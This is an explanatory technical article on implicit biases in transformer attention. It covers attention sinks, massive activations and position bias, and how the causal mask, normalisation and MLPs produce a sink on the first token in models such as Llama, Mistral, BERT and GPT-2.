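# Implicit biases in transformer attention: how they arise and what they mean for interpreting and controlling models

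## What does attention do, and what counts as a bias nobody specified?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and computes a vector of numbers for each one. Attention is the operation that moves information between those vectors. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and their attention shows regular preferences that no engineer wrote into the code. Certain tokens with little meaning receive a large share of the attention, and text at the start and end of an input tends to affect the output more than text in the middle. These preferences are implicit biases, and they come from the architecture, the random numbers a model starts with, or training.

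*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with one half to encode the source sentence and another to generate the translation. Most language models today keep only the generating half, the decoder, and its basic design has changed little. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka finds open models up to 2026 structurally close to GPT-2 (2019). A description of one layer therefore applies, with small changes, to most models in use.

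### One token through one layer

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) uses the example "The key to the cabinets". A model that continues this fragment has to choose between "is" and "are". It makes the prediction from the vector of the last token, "cabinets", but the correct verb depends on "key". The information that "key" is singular therefore has to reach the position of "cabinets".

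The model first looks up a vector for "cabinets" in a table. That vector is the initial value of the token's residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. What one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them cancels it.

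Each layer works on a normalised copy of the stream. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries. In both methods, a single very large entry increases the divisor and shrinks all the others. The 2017 design normalised after each addition, but most current models normalise before each operation instead, so nothing rescales the stream itself between layers and its values can grow.

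An attention head multiplies the normalised vector x by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The query encodes what context is relevant to the token, the key is compared with other tokens' queries, and the value holds the information the head will pass on. The score between token i and token j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by √d_k, where d_k is the length of those vectors. Vaswani and colleagues explain that without this division, scores would tend to grow with d_k. If the entries of the query and key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d_k, so with their d_k of 64 a typical undivided score would be around 8 in size. Scores that large push the next step, the softmax, into a region where gradients nearly vanish and learning stalls.

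Softmax turns token i's scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Softmax weights are always positive and always sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. So even when no key matches the query, a head must still distribute a total weight of one across the tokens. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports this constraint as a widely discussed explanation for attention sinks, the tokens that receive attention out of proportion to their meaning.

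The head then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. If "cabinets" puts most of its weight on "key", the sum consists mostly of the value of "key", which may well include that it is singular. A layer runs many heads side by side (eight in the original model), and an output matrix maps their results back to the width of the residual stream, to which the layer adds them. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to each head adding its own contribution independently. They also distinguish where a head gets information, which the queries and keys determine, from what it copies, which the value and output matrices determine. A head can therefore put a weight of 0.9 on a token and still copy almost nothing from it, if the token's value vector is close to zero.

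The last step is a feed-forward network, or MLP, which in the 2017 version computes

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The MLP widens the vector (from 512 entries to 2,048 in that model), sets negative entries to zero and narrows the vector back to its original size. The layer then adds the result to the stream. The MLP handles each token separately, so tokens exchange information only through attention. After the last layer, a final normalisation and one more matrix turn the vector for "cabinets" into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

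### The causal mask and the encoding of position

A model trained to predict the next token must not have access to that token. The causal mask blocks access by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its attention weight zero. Each token can therefore attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

This makes positions unequal. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is 1 in every head, whatever the text. Every later token can attend to the first one, but no other token can attend to the last one, "cabinets". In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) draw the mask as a graph with an arrow from each token to all the tokens that can attend to it. Only the first token has arrows to every other token.

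Without a mask, attention ignores the order of tokens. Shuffling the input shuffles the outputs in the same way and leaves them otherwise unchanged, as Li (2026) explains in *Position Encoding in Transformers*. "Key" would get the same vector in "the key to the cabinets" as in "the cabinets to the key". Designers therefore add a positional encoding. The original transformer added a pattern of sines and cosines to each token's starting vector.

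*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which is now the common choice. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of entries, treats each pair as a point in the plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. It doesn't rotate the values. A query at position m turns by mθ and a key at position n by nθ, so their dot product depends on position only through the difference (n − m)θ. With θ = 0.1, tokens at positions 5 and 2 differ by an angle of 0.3, and so do tokens at positions 105 and 102. Each pair has its own θ, so the model can use fast-turning pairs to distinguish neighbouring tokens and slow-turning pairs to track long distances.

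Su and colleagues list a dependency that decays with distance among RoPE's properties, which suggests a built-in preference for nearby tokens. Li's survey rightly qualifies this by noting that each pair's contribution oscillates with distance, so the dependency need not decay for a given query and key. Another method, ALiBi, specifies the preference explicitly by subtracting from each score a penalty proportional to distance.

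Models no longer all apply RoPE in the same way at every layer. Enouen and Galhotra (2026) compared eight families of open models in *Shifting Mechanisms*. Four apply RoPE uniformly, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 vary its settings between layers, and SmolLM3 and Command R7B leave it out of some layers. The layers without RoPE still have the causal mask, which favours early tokens and so provides rough information about token order without any positional encoding.

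### What "bias" means

An attention bias is a systematic tendency for some tokens or positions to get more attention, or have more effect, than others, whatever the text is about. The same papers also use "bias" in other senses, which are easy to confuse.

A bias parameter is a learned constant that a layer adds whatever its input, such as b₁ and b₂ in the MLP formula. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses "bias" in this sense when it concludes that a sink acts "more like key biases". The "linear biases" in ALiBi's full name are also numbers added to a score, but ALiBi's designers chose them.

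An optimiser's implicit bias is its tendency to reach particular solutions when many fit the data equally well. The textbook case is linear regression with more unknowns than data points. Gradient descent that starts from zero reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, although the loss has no term that favours small weights. An optimiser's bias may help to cause an attention bias, but it is a property of the training algorithm, not of the finished model.

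Social stereotypes in a model's outputs, such as the assumption that a nurse is a woman, belong to a separate field of research. They concern what the text says about people, whereas an attention preference that persists on strings of random tokens has no such content.

### Structural and emergent biases

A structural bias comes from the architecture and exists before training. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed 10,000 sequences of random tokens to models with random weights and recorded which next token each model ranked first. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, a model without bias would rank any given token first about 0.002% of the time. An untrained GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters ranked the same token first for up to 10.2% of the sequences. Changing the random seed changed which token this was, so the architecture produces the bias and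 the seed determines which token it favours. The effect was far weaker in a small LLaMA-2-style model, where no token ranked first for more than 0.09% of the sequences.

An emergent bias appears during training without anyone specifying it. Gu and colleagues trained a LLaMA-style model of about 60 million parameters for 20,000 steps, using an objective that rewarded only correct next-token predictions. They tracked the model's sink rate, the share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeded 0.3. The sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then grew more pronounced.

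A structural bias may give rise to an emergent one. Li and colleagues, for example, trace the attention sink to a difference between positions that already exists in the untrained network.

### Attention weights and cumulative influence

An attention weight describes one head in one layer. In the first layer, it refers to the input tokens themselves. By the second layer, the vector at the position of "to" contains information from "The" and "key", so a head that attends to "to" draws on all three words. The cumulative influence of an input token on a later one is its total effect through all such routes across all layers.

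Abnar and Zuidema proposed a simple way to estimate it, called attention rollout. The method multiplies the weights along each route from the input token to the later vector, then adds up the routes, which is the same as multiplying the layers' attention matrices together. To represent the residual stream, which carries each token's own vector past the attention step, they average each attention matrix with the identity matrix.

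Three tokens and two layers are enough to show how much the measures can differ. If every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the third token gives each of the three a weight of one third in both layers. But the first token reaches the third by three routes, whose weights add up to 0.61: directly (1/3 × 1), through the second token (1/3 × 1/2), and through the third token's own first-layer vector (1/3 × 1/3).

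| Effect on the third token | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, in either layer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Influence after two layers, attention only | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Influence after two layers, with the residual stream | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Perfectly even attention strongly favors the start of the text, and it favors both ends when the residual stream is included. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) works out the same arithmetic for deep networks and long texts. To check the result, Chowdhury measured how much a small change in each input vector altered the final vector in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model on 2,048 tokens. Influence was high at both ends and low in the middle, even though the expected attention weights were uniform.

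He goes on to call the build-up at the start the true origin of attention sinks, but this confuses cumulative influence with attention weights. A sink is a pattern in the attention weights, and in his untrained network the weights don't favor any position. Wu and colleagues' wording invites the same confusion. They write that the causal mask biases "attention" toward earlier positions, but their theorem concerns the product of the attention matrices across layers, which is cumulative influence.

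Rollout is an approximation too. It ignores the size of the value vectors and everything the MLPs do, and its half-and-half split is a convention. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) replaces that split with an estimate, for each layer, of how much attention contributes relative to the residual stream. Abnar and Zuidema tested their version of rollout by replacing input tokens one at a time and recording how much the prediction changed. In a six-layer model without a causal mask, the last layer's raw attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with that measure, and rollout had 0.71. On a sentiment model, they compared both methods against gradients, and both correlations were near 0.1.

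These distinctions matter when inspecting a model or explaining its mistakes. Suppose an attention map for "The key to the cabinets" shows most heads putting most of their weight on "The". The word is probably a sink whose value vector contributes almost nothing, but a reader who equates weight with importance will conclude that it decides the verb. MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* gives the example of a lawyer using a model to find a phrase in a 30-page affidavit. The model is more likely to find the right text if it is on the first or last pages. A model that misses a phrase on page 15 may still be able to recognise it. Moving the passage to page 1 and asking again is an easy first test. A lawyer who skips it may blame the model's grasp of legal language for an error caused by the passage's position.

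## Which tokens absorb attention?

The word "The" in "The key to the cabinets" is a typical attention sink in that it comes first and carries little meaning. In other models, special markers, punctuation or plain patches of an image attract the attention instead. In 2019, four years before the pattern had a name, researchers described it in BERT, a transformer without a causal mask that learns by filling in hidden words. BERT's input format adds two special tokens, [CLS] at the start and [SEP] at the end of each passage.

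In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT-base, which has 144 attention heads in 12 layers, on 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens. Heads in early layers attended heavily to [CLS], heads in middle layers to [SEP], and heads in the last layers to full stops and commas. In layers 6 to 10, [SEP] received more than half of all attention. Because [SEP] occurs twice per segment, it would receive about 1/64 of the attention in a 128-token segment if attention were spread evenly.

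Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to [SEP] as a "no-op", a way of doing nothing when its function doesn't apply. In a head that links direct objects to their verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attended to [SEP]. They also measured how sensitive the model's loss was to each attention weight, and found that from layer 5 on, changing the attention to [SEP] made almost no difference. They doubted that [SEP] was collecting a summary of the passage for other heads to use, because it put more than 90% of its own attention on itself and the other [SEP], and so took in little of the passage.

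Clark and colleagues noted that [CLS] and [SEP] are always present, and that full stops and commas are the most common tokens except for "the". Frequency alone can't explain why these tokens absorb attention, because "the" would then absorb the most.

The pattern persisted after fine-tuning. BERT classifies text using the final vector of [CLS], and *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) reports that in the last layer [CLS] attended most to [SEP] on most tasks and to punctuation on the rest. According to *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of the early studies, fewer than half of the heads in fine-tuned BERT had the varied attention patterns that could encode linguistic structure.

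### The cache that failed

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across the same behaviour in causal language models while trying to save memory. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache, which grows with every token. An obvious way to limit its size is a sliding window, which keeps only the keys and values of the most recent tokens.

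They tried this with Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is. With the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, perplexity was 5,158.07. With the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020, it fell to 5.40. When they replaced the first four tokens with newlines, it was 5.60, so the content of the opening tokens hardly mattered.

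Their attention maps of the smaller Llama 2 7B suggest why the window failed. Beyond the first two layers, heads consistently put heavy weight on the first token. Suppose a head puts 0.8 on that token and 0.2 on the others combined. If the first token leaves the cache, the remaining weights must still sum to one, so each grows fivefold. A head that normally adds little to the residual stream then adds much more.

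A pure sliding window, which drops the initial tokens, harmed some models far more than others. On 400,000 tokens of books, it gave Llama 2 7B a perplexity of 3,359.95 and MPT-7B one of 460.29. Falcon-7B's perplexity was only 17.90, compared with 12.12 when one initial token was kept. Xiao and colleagues conclude that keeping one or two initial tokens doesn't fully restore a model's performance. Their results support this only for Llama 2 7B, whose perplexity was 11.88 with one token and 9.59 with four. One token was enough for Falcon, MPT and Pythia.

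Xiao recounts in MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* that he took the name "attention sink" from graph theory, where a sink is a node with incoming arrows but no outgoing ones.

### The sink rate

Xiao and colleagues showed sinks in pictures of attention maps, which are hard to compare across hundreds of heads. Gu and colleagues turned them into a number. For head h in layer l, they average the attention that token k receives from itself and from every later token in a text of T tokens:

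α_k(l,h) = (1 / (T − k + 1)) Σ_{i=k..T} A_ik(l,h)

The sink rate of position k is the share of heads in which this average exceeds a threshold ε. In a model with L layers of H heads each,

Sink_k = (1 / LH) Σ_l Σ_h 1[α_k(l,h) > ε]

where 1[...] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Gu and colleagues use ε = 0.3 and T = 64, and acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best threshold. They obtained these first-token sink rates for existing models:

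| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | Chat version, natural text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | – |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 88.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 92.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 91.7% | – | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 98.9% |

The sink persists on random tokens, so it doesn't depend on sensible text. Sink rates were also similar across 17 domains, from computer code to legal opinions. Chat training had little effect on the rate in the Llama models but lowered it by nine percentage points in Mistral-7B, though Gu and colleagues call the effect insignificant. Sinks appear in models as small as a Pythia with 14 million parameters and as large as Llama 3.1 with 405 billion.

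The sink rate also depends on the length of the text, because early tokens have few others to attend to. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the average attention on the first token is (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/T) / T. This is 0.07 for 64 tokens, far below the threshold, but 0.34 for eight tokens, so a head with no preference would count as having a sink.

In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) used a threshold of 0.2 and found high sink rates in texts made of one token repeated 16 times, but not in longer texts. If each token in a 16-token text spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the first token still receives 0.21 on average. Sink rates are therefore comparable only between texts of the same length.

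The survey by Su and colleagues describes a criterion with the opposite fault. It counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds a large multiple of the average over all tokens, for instance 1,000 times. Each token's outgoing weights sum to one, so the average total received is one, and no token can receive more than the number of tokens in the text. With a threshold of 1,000 times the average, a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer therefore can't contain a sink.

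### Huge in the residual stream, small as key and value

A sink token also has unusual activations inside the model. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few enormous values in the residual stream, which they named massive activations. They loosely define a massive activation as one whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. For a short sentence, a middle layer of Llama 2 7B holds about 40,000 values, of which at most four are massive. The largest was 2,622, while the median was 0.2. In Mixtral-8x7B the largest reached 7,100, and in Llama 2 70B some exceeded 15,000.

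These values always occur in the same few dimensions, regardless of the text (1415 and 2533 in Llama 2 7B). They appear abruptly in layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and shrink in the last layers. From layer 3 on, most of the attention goes to the tokens that have these values.

Sun and colleagues then changed the massive activations in the layer where they first appear. When they set the four massive activations of Llama 2 7B to zero, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.47 to infinity, and its average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 other texts also did no harm, leaving perplexity at 5.47. The model depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the particular text, so they work like a bias parameter.

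Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, the first token's vector in the residual stream is much longer than those of other tokens, but its keys and values are much shorter. They found the same combination in Llama 2, GPT-2, Mistral and Pythia. A long vector can produce short keys and values because attention heads work on a normalised copy of the stream.

The first token's key is short, but it can still get a high score because the other tokens' queries point in nearly the same direction. The score depends on the dot product of the query and key, which is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The first token's value vector is also short, so the token contributes little to the head's output. Su and colleagues treat this mismatch between attention and contribution as the essential property of a sink. The sink rate measures only attention, so it can be high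 even when the first token contributes substantially to the output.

### Differences between model families

The first token isn't always the only sink. Sun and colleagues sorted language models by where their massive activations appear:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | Llama 2 13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and the first full stop or newline | Llama 2 7B and its chat version |
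| First token, various delimiters, and weak words such as "and", "from" and "of" | Llama 2 70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

Three sizes of Llama 2 fall into three different rows of the table, so a model's family doesn't determine which tokens become sinks. Xiao and colleagues ran their newline test on Llama 2 13B, where only the first token carries massive activations, so the result is good evidence that position matters in that model. The same test would have been ambiguous on Llama 2 7B, where a newline can be a sink in its own right.

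Many models put a special beginning-of-sequence token, BOS, before every text, which raises the question of whether the sink belongs to BOS or to the first position. Kiya and colleagues separated the two by swapping BOS with the token at position 16, and also by leaving it out. These are their sink rates on 64-token texts:

| Model | First position, BOS in place | First position, BOS moved | BOS at position 16 | First position, no BOS |
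|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93% | 92% | 76% | 93% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99% | 89% | 43% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B (v0.3) | 98% | 17% | 64% | 3% |

In the Llama models, attention goes to BOS wherever it appears and to whichever token comes first. Qwen2-7B and Pythia-1B, which don't use BOS, also had first-token rates of 82% and 73%, respectively. In Mistral, the sink depends almost entirely on BOS.

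Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* Removing BOS reduced the rate from 87.5% to 1.9% in Mistral, but only from 93.7% to 89.4% in Llama 3.1 8B. These averages over all layers hide the fact that Llama's small drop came entirely from the first two. From the third layer on, its rate was about 95% with or without BOS.

They attribute Mistral's behaviour to sliding-window attention, which prevents later tokens from attending to the first one. This can't be the full explanation, because when Gu and colleagues trained small models with sliding windows, those with a large enough window still formed a sink on the first token, even without BOS.

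Mistral may still have a sink despite its first-token rate of 1.9%, because that metric looks only at position 1. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) found that without BOS, Mistral's massive activations appear at the first full stop. With BOS at the start, they appeared at BOS instead, and with BOS inserted after the full stop, they appeared at both tokens. Oh and colleagues also write that Llama 2 responds to the starting position and not to BOS, but Kiya and colleagues' 76% for a displaced BOS contradicts this, at least for the 7B model.

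GPT-2 differs again because it adds a learned vector for each position to the token's starting vector. Gu and colleagues gave GPT2-XL texts of one repeated token and swapped the position vectors for positions 1 and 5. The sink moved with the vector, so position 5 had a sink rate of 57.6% and position 1 had 1.4%.

Some sinks appear only deep in the network and far into a text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when DeepSeek-14B processed long reasoning texts, BOS and two chat-template tokens were sinks from the early layers on. Tokens at positions 1120, 2768 and 9530 behaved normally up to layer 22 and then became sinks too. Such secondary sinks fall on tokens with little meaning, attract less attention than BOS and last for 2 to 22 layers.

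Wong and colleagues found these sinks in the Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ families, but not in CodeLlama and several others. The standard test uses 64 tokens, so it can't reveal a sink at position 1120. Wong and colleagues' method identifies sinks by their close similarity to BOS in the residual stream, so it would also miss any sink without that similarity.

First-token sinks persist in newer designs. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a model that selects which parts of a text to attend to. Many of its heads still put considerable weight on the first token. Adding a learned parameter to absorb that attention worked in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others.

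### Sinks in image models

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. It has no causal mask, so no patch has the first token's special status. Sinks still form, but their positions change from image to image.

Sun and colleagues found massive activations in the large versions of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, with fewer than four per image. These activations start later in the network than in language models but serve a similar function. In CLIP, setting the two largest to zero reduced accuracy significantly, while setting them to their averages hardly affected it. A third model, MAE, had no massive activations but had one dimension that was large at every patch, so not all vision transformers single out a few tokens.

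Su and colleagues report that the image patches that attract attention tend to show uniform background, often near the edge of the image. These patches have small value vectors, as sink tokens do in language models. Some newer vision transformers include extra "register" tokens, which absorb the attention instead. Models that process both text and images can have sinks on BOS and on background patches at once.

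## How does a trained model build an attention sink?

A Llama-style model applies the same weights to every token, and RoPE encodes only the distances between tokens. If a text has no BOS token, only the causal mask distinguishes the first token from the others. Yet within a few layers, that token has a massive activation in the residual stream, a key that attracts most queries, and a value vector close to zero.

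A trained model builds an attention sink in four steps. The causal mask keeps the first token's attention output from mixing with other tokens. This causes an early MLP to add a massive activation to the token's vector. Normalisation then turns the enlarged vector into a nearly fixed one, and in many heads the queries point towards the key that this vector produces. GPT-2 forms its sink in a partly different way.

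### An unmixed attention output

Every later token can receive a weighted average of several value vectors, while the first token receives only its own. Averaging cancels out differences between vectors, and Peng and colleagues calculate how much this matters. They treat each value vector as having length 1, with a component of length α in a direction u that all tokens share and a random component at right angles to it. If a token attends with weights p_i, the expected squared length of its attention output is

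α² + (1 − α²) Σ p_i²

For the first token, this equals 1. With α² = 0.25 and attention spread evenly over 16 tokens, it is about 0.30, giving a length of 0.54. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B without BOS, the measured length fell from 0.87 at the first token to 0.82 at the second, 0.66 at the ninth and 0.61 at the 33rd. The first two lengths differ by only 6%, so length alone is a weak signal for the model to use.

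Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, looked at variance instead. They gave Llama 2 7B sequences of random tokens and measured how much the attention output at each position varied from one sequence to another. It varied most at the first position and dropped sharply after that. They then made sinks at a position of their choice, in two ways. Blocking a token in the middle of the text from attending to earlier tokens turned it into a sink. So did exaggerating the difference between its attention output o and the average value vector μ:

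o′ = μ + λ(o − μ)

Multiplying the whole output by λ didn't create a sink, so the vector's length isn't the cause. Variance can't be the direct trigger either, because it is measured across many texts and the model processes one at a time. The second intervention changes how far a single vector lies from the average.

Peng and colleagues' formula supports Li and colleagues. Averaging shrinks the random components of the attention output and keeps the shared one, so the outputs at later tokens are closer to u. In the example above, the output has a cosine of 0.5 with u at the first token and about 0.92 at a token that averages over 16. Yet Peng and colleagues describe the first token's attention output as more stable in direction across texts than the others, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. The stable direction that Peng and colleagues observe at the first token must therefore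 come from a later step.

Texts made of one repeated token provide a further test, because averaging identical value vectors gives the same vector. Gu and colleagues proved that in models with RoPE, all copies of the token have identical residual stream vectors. They all get massive activations, and attention spreads out over them. The first-token sink rate of Llama 2 7B fell from 92.5% on natural text to zero on repeated tokens. GPT2-XL, whose position vectors distinguish the copies, still had a rate of 62.3%.

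Peng and colleagues also repeated only the opening token. With eight copies of BOS instead of one, the loss of Llama 3.2 1B on the rest of the text rose from 3.22 to 3.92. With eight copies of the first ordinary token and no BOS, it rose only from 3.32 to 3.66. They conclude that a sink based on position is more stable than one based on BOS. But a string of BOS tokens is much rarer in training data than a repeated word, which could explain the difference.

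### From a small difference to a massive activation

The MLPs in these models multiply two projections of their input h:

y = W_down [SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h)]

Here ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Both factors can grow with the input, so the output can grow with the square of the input.

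Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that in Llama 2 7B this amplification depends on the input's direction. An input that points in one particular direction produces extreme values in several dimensions at once. They also placed every vocabulary item in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items developed massive activations there, and most exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training. Items rarely developed massive activations at later positions.

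Sun and colleagues attribute this to a fixed linear map that attention applies to the first token, turning its vector towards the trigger direction. This explanation is incomplete, because the same value and output matrices also act on every later token. Peng and colleagues at least show where the first token becomes distinct from later ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, after they subtracted the output of one first-layer head, first tokens from different texts already formed a separate cluster inside the first layer's MLP.

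Full stops and newlines can become sinks in a similar way. Sun and colleagues found that in many early-layer heads these tokens attend mainly to themselves, so their attention output also contains little from other tokens. By this explanation, every full stop should become a sink, but in Llama 2 7B only the first full stop or newline does.

Li and colleagues traced the amplification in Llama 2 7B to neuron 7890 in the second layer's MLP, which responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to later ones. Its output weights are concentrated in a few dimensions, including 2533, one of the two that hold the model's massive activations. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a different method and identified the same neuron, along with one other.

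Mao and colleagues looked one step earlier, at the MLP's input. In a random five-token text, the first token's input to the second MLP of Llama 3.2 1B had a value of 8.8 in dimension 894 and less than 2 in every other dimension. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.1 in that dimension. When they gave the MLP random vectors, moving the largest entry into dimension 894 produced massive activations, but moving it into either of two other dimensions didn't. They prove that as one input entry x grows, the output approaches x² times a fixed vector, so doubling a large x roughly quadruples the output.

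They then overwrote this entry for the first token in ten ordinary sentences. Unmodified, the entry averaged 8.81, and the first token received 89% of the attention in the next layer. That share stayed near 89% for all values down to −2.5 and fell to about 46% at −7.5 and below. Mao and colleagues conclude that this one dimension controls massive activations, but their result shows only that a strongly negative value can switch the sink off. A value near zero, which ordinary tokens have, leaves the sink intact, so the other dimensions must be enough to produce it.

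The layer at which the amplification happens depends on the model:

| Model | Layer whose MLP writes the massive activation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 of 32 | Sun and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 and 5 of 28 | Sun and colleagues |
| QwQ-32B | 5 of 64 | Mao and colleagues |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 of 36 | Sun and colleagues |

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, argue that massive activations emerge in a single layer. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 7, where the normalisation before the MLP enlarges the first token more than the others. The normalisation's learned scale is greatest in dimensions where that token is strong, and the MLP then does most of the amplification. Qwen2.5 7B is an exception because it uses two layers. Peng and colleagues describe a circuit in Llama that completes the process within two layers, but not all models do this. They note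 that the sink in Qwen3-4B becomes prominent only after layer 7.

### A nearly fixed key

Later attention heads work on a normalised copy of this enlarged vector. If one of a vector's 4,096 entries is 2,000 and the others are about 1 in size, its root mean square is about 31. RMSNorm therefore reduces the large entry to 64 and the others to about 0.03, before applying the learned scale. This almost removes the differences between one first token and another. In the third layer of Llama 2 7B, Li and colleagues measured a magnitude of 1.26 in dimension 2533 after normalisation, compared with an average of 0.005.

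The result is nearly the same vector for every text. Peng and colleagues found that after two layers of Llama 3.1 8B, first tokens from different texts had a cosine similarity close to 1, even without BOS. Shi and colleagues found the same in Qwen3-4B from layer 7 on, and the direction stayed stable through the later layers. Adding a small vector to a long one barely changes its direction. If the small vector δ is at right angles to the long one, the normalised copy changes by only δ/r, where r is the long vector's root mean square. Peng and colleagues derive this for changes during training, but it also applies to what later layers add.

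A head computes the first token's key by multiplying this nearly constant vector by its key matrix, so the key also hardly depends on the text. Gu and colleagues measured the queries and keys of Llama 3 8B after RoPE had rotated them. The cosine between query and key was much larger for the first token's key than for other keys, although the product of the query and key lengths was comparatively small.

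A token with a short key can receive most of the attention if its key aligns much better with the query than the other keys do. Suppose a query has length 16, the first token's key has length 4, and their cosine is 0.8. Their dot product is 51.2, which gives a score of 4.5 after division by √128. If each of the 63 other tokens has a key of length 12 but a cosine of −0.1, each scores −1.7, and the first token receives 89% of the attention.

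Not every head has a sink, because heads have different query matrices. Sun and colleagues found that ordinary queries lie closer to the first token's key than to other keys only in heads with a sink. Li and colleagues found that in the third layer of Llama 2 7B, the heads whose query matrix has a main direction close to the first token's key gave that key a positive score for almost every query.

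The value vector is also a matrix times the nearly constant input. A few dimensions dominate that input, so small weights in the matching rows of the value matrix are enough to make the value vector short.

### Sinks without massive activations

Some sinks form without the second step. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, counted a layer as having a sink when at least half of its heads put an average weight above 0.3 on the first token. In Qwen3, the sink formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for another 40, but activations rose abruptly at layer 6 for both groups. The early sinks therefore formed before the massive activation, though the strict criterion for an abrupt rise may have missed a smaller increase that preceded them.

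Yang and Song also changed how the variation among all the token vectors was distributed over different directions. They made this change after a layer had computed its attention, so it could affect only later layers. Compared with random edits of the same size, it weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 and strengthened them in GPT-OSS. Sink strength differed by only about 0.01 to 0.06, so this is evidence of a contributing factor, not a main cause.

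Peng and colleagues removed the need for an MLP to mark the first token by training a model that reserved 16 dimensions of the residual stream for the first token and the rest for later tokens. Its sink rate was about 71%, compared with 54% for the standard design, although its vectors were much shorter. Sinks also formed when Sun and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing the normalisation.

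### The route in GPT-2

GPT-2's learned position vectors already mark the first token, so the model doesn't have to infer which token is first from the absence of mixing. GPT-2 also adds a learned bias b_q to every query. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, show how the two combine in the 124-million-parameter version. Leaving out the division by √d_k, the score between tokens i and j is

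(x_i W_q + b_q) · (x_j W_k + b_k)

Multiplying this out gives four terms, one of which is b_q · (x_j W_k). It depends only on the token that receives attention, so it raises that token's score equally for every query. In layers 4 to 11, this term is far larger for the first token than for any other.

When the first layer's MLP processes the first position vector, it produces extreme values in dimensions 138, 378 and 447. The key weights in these dimensions line up with the query bias, b_q, so the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as b_q. The keys for other positions point away from it.

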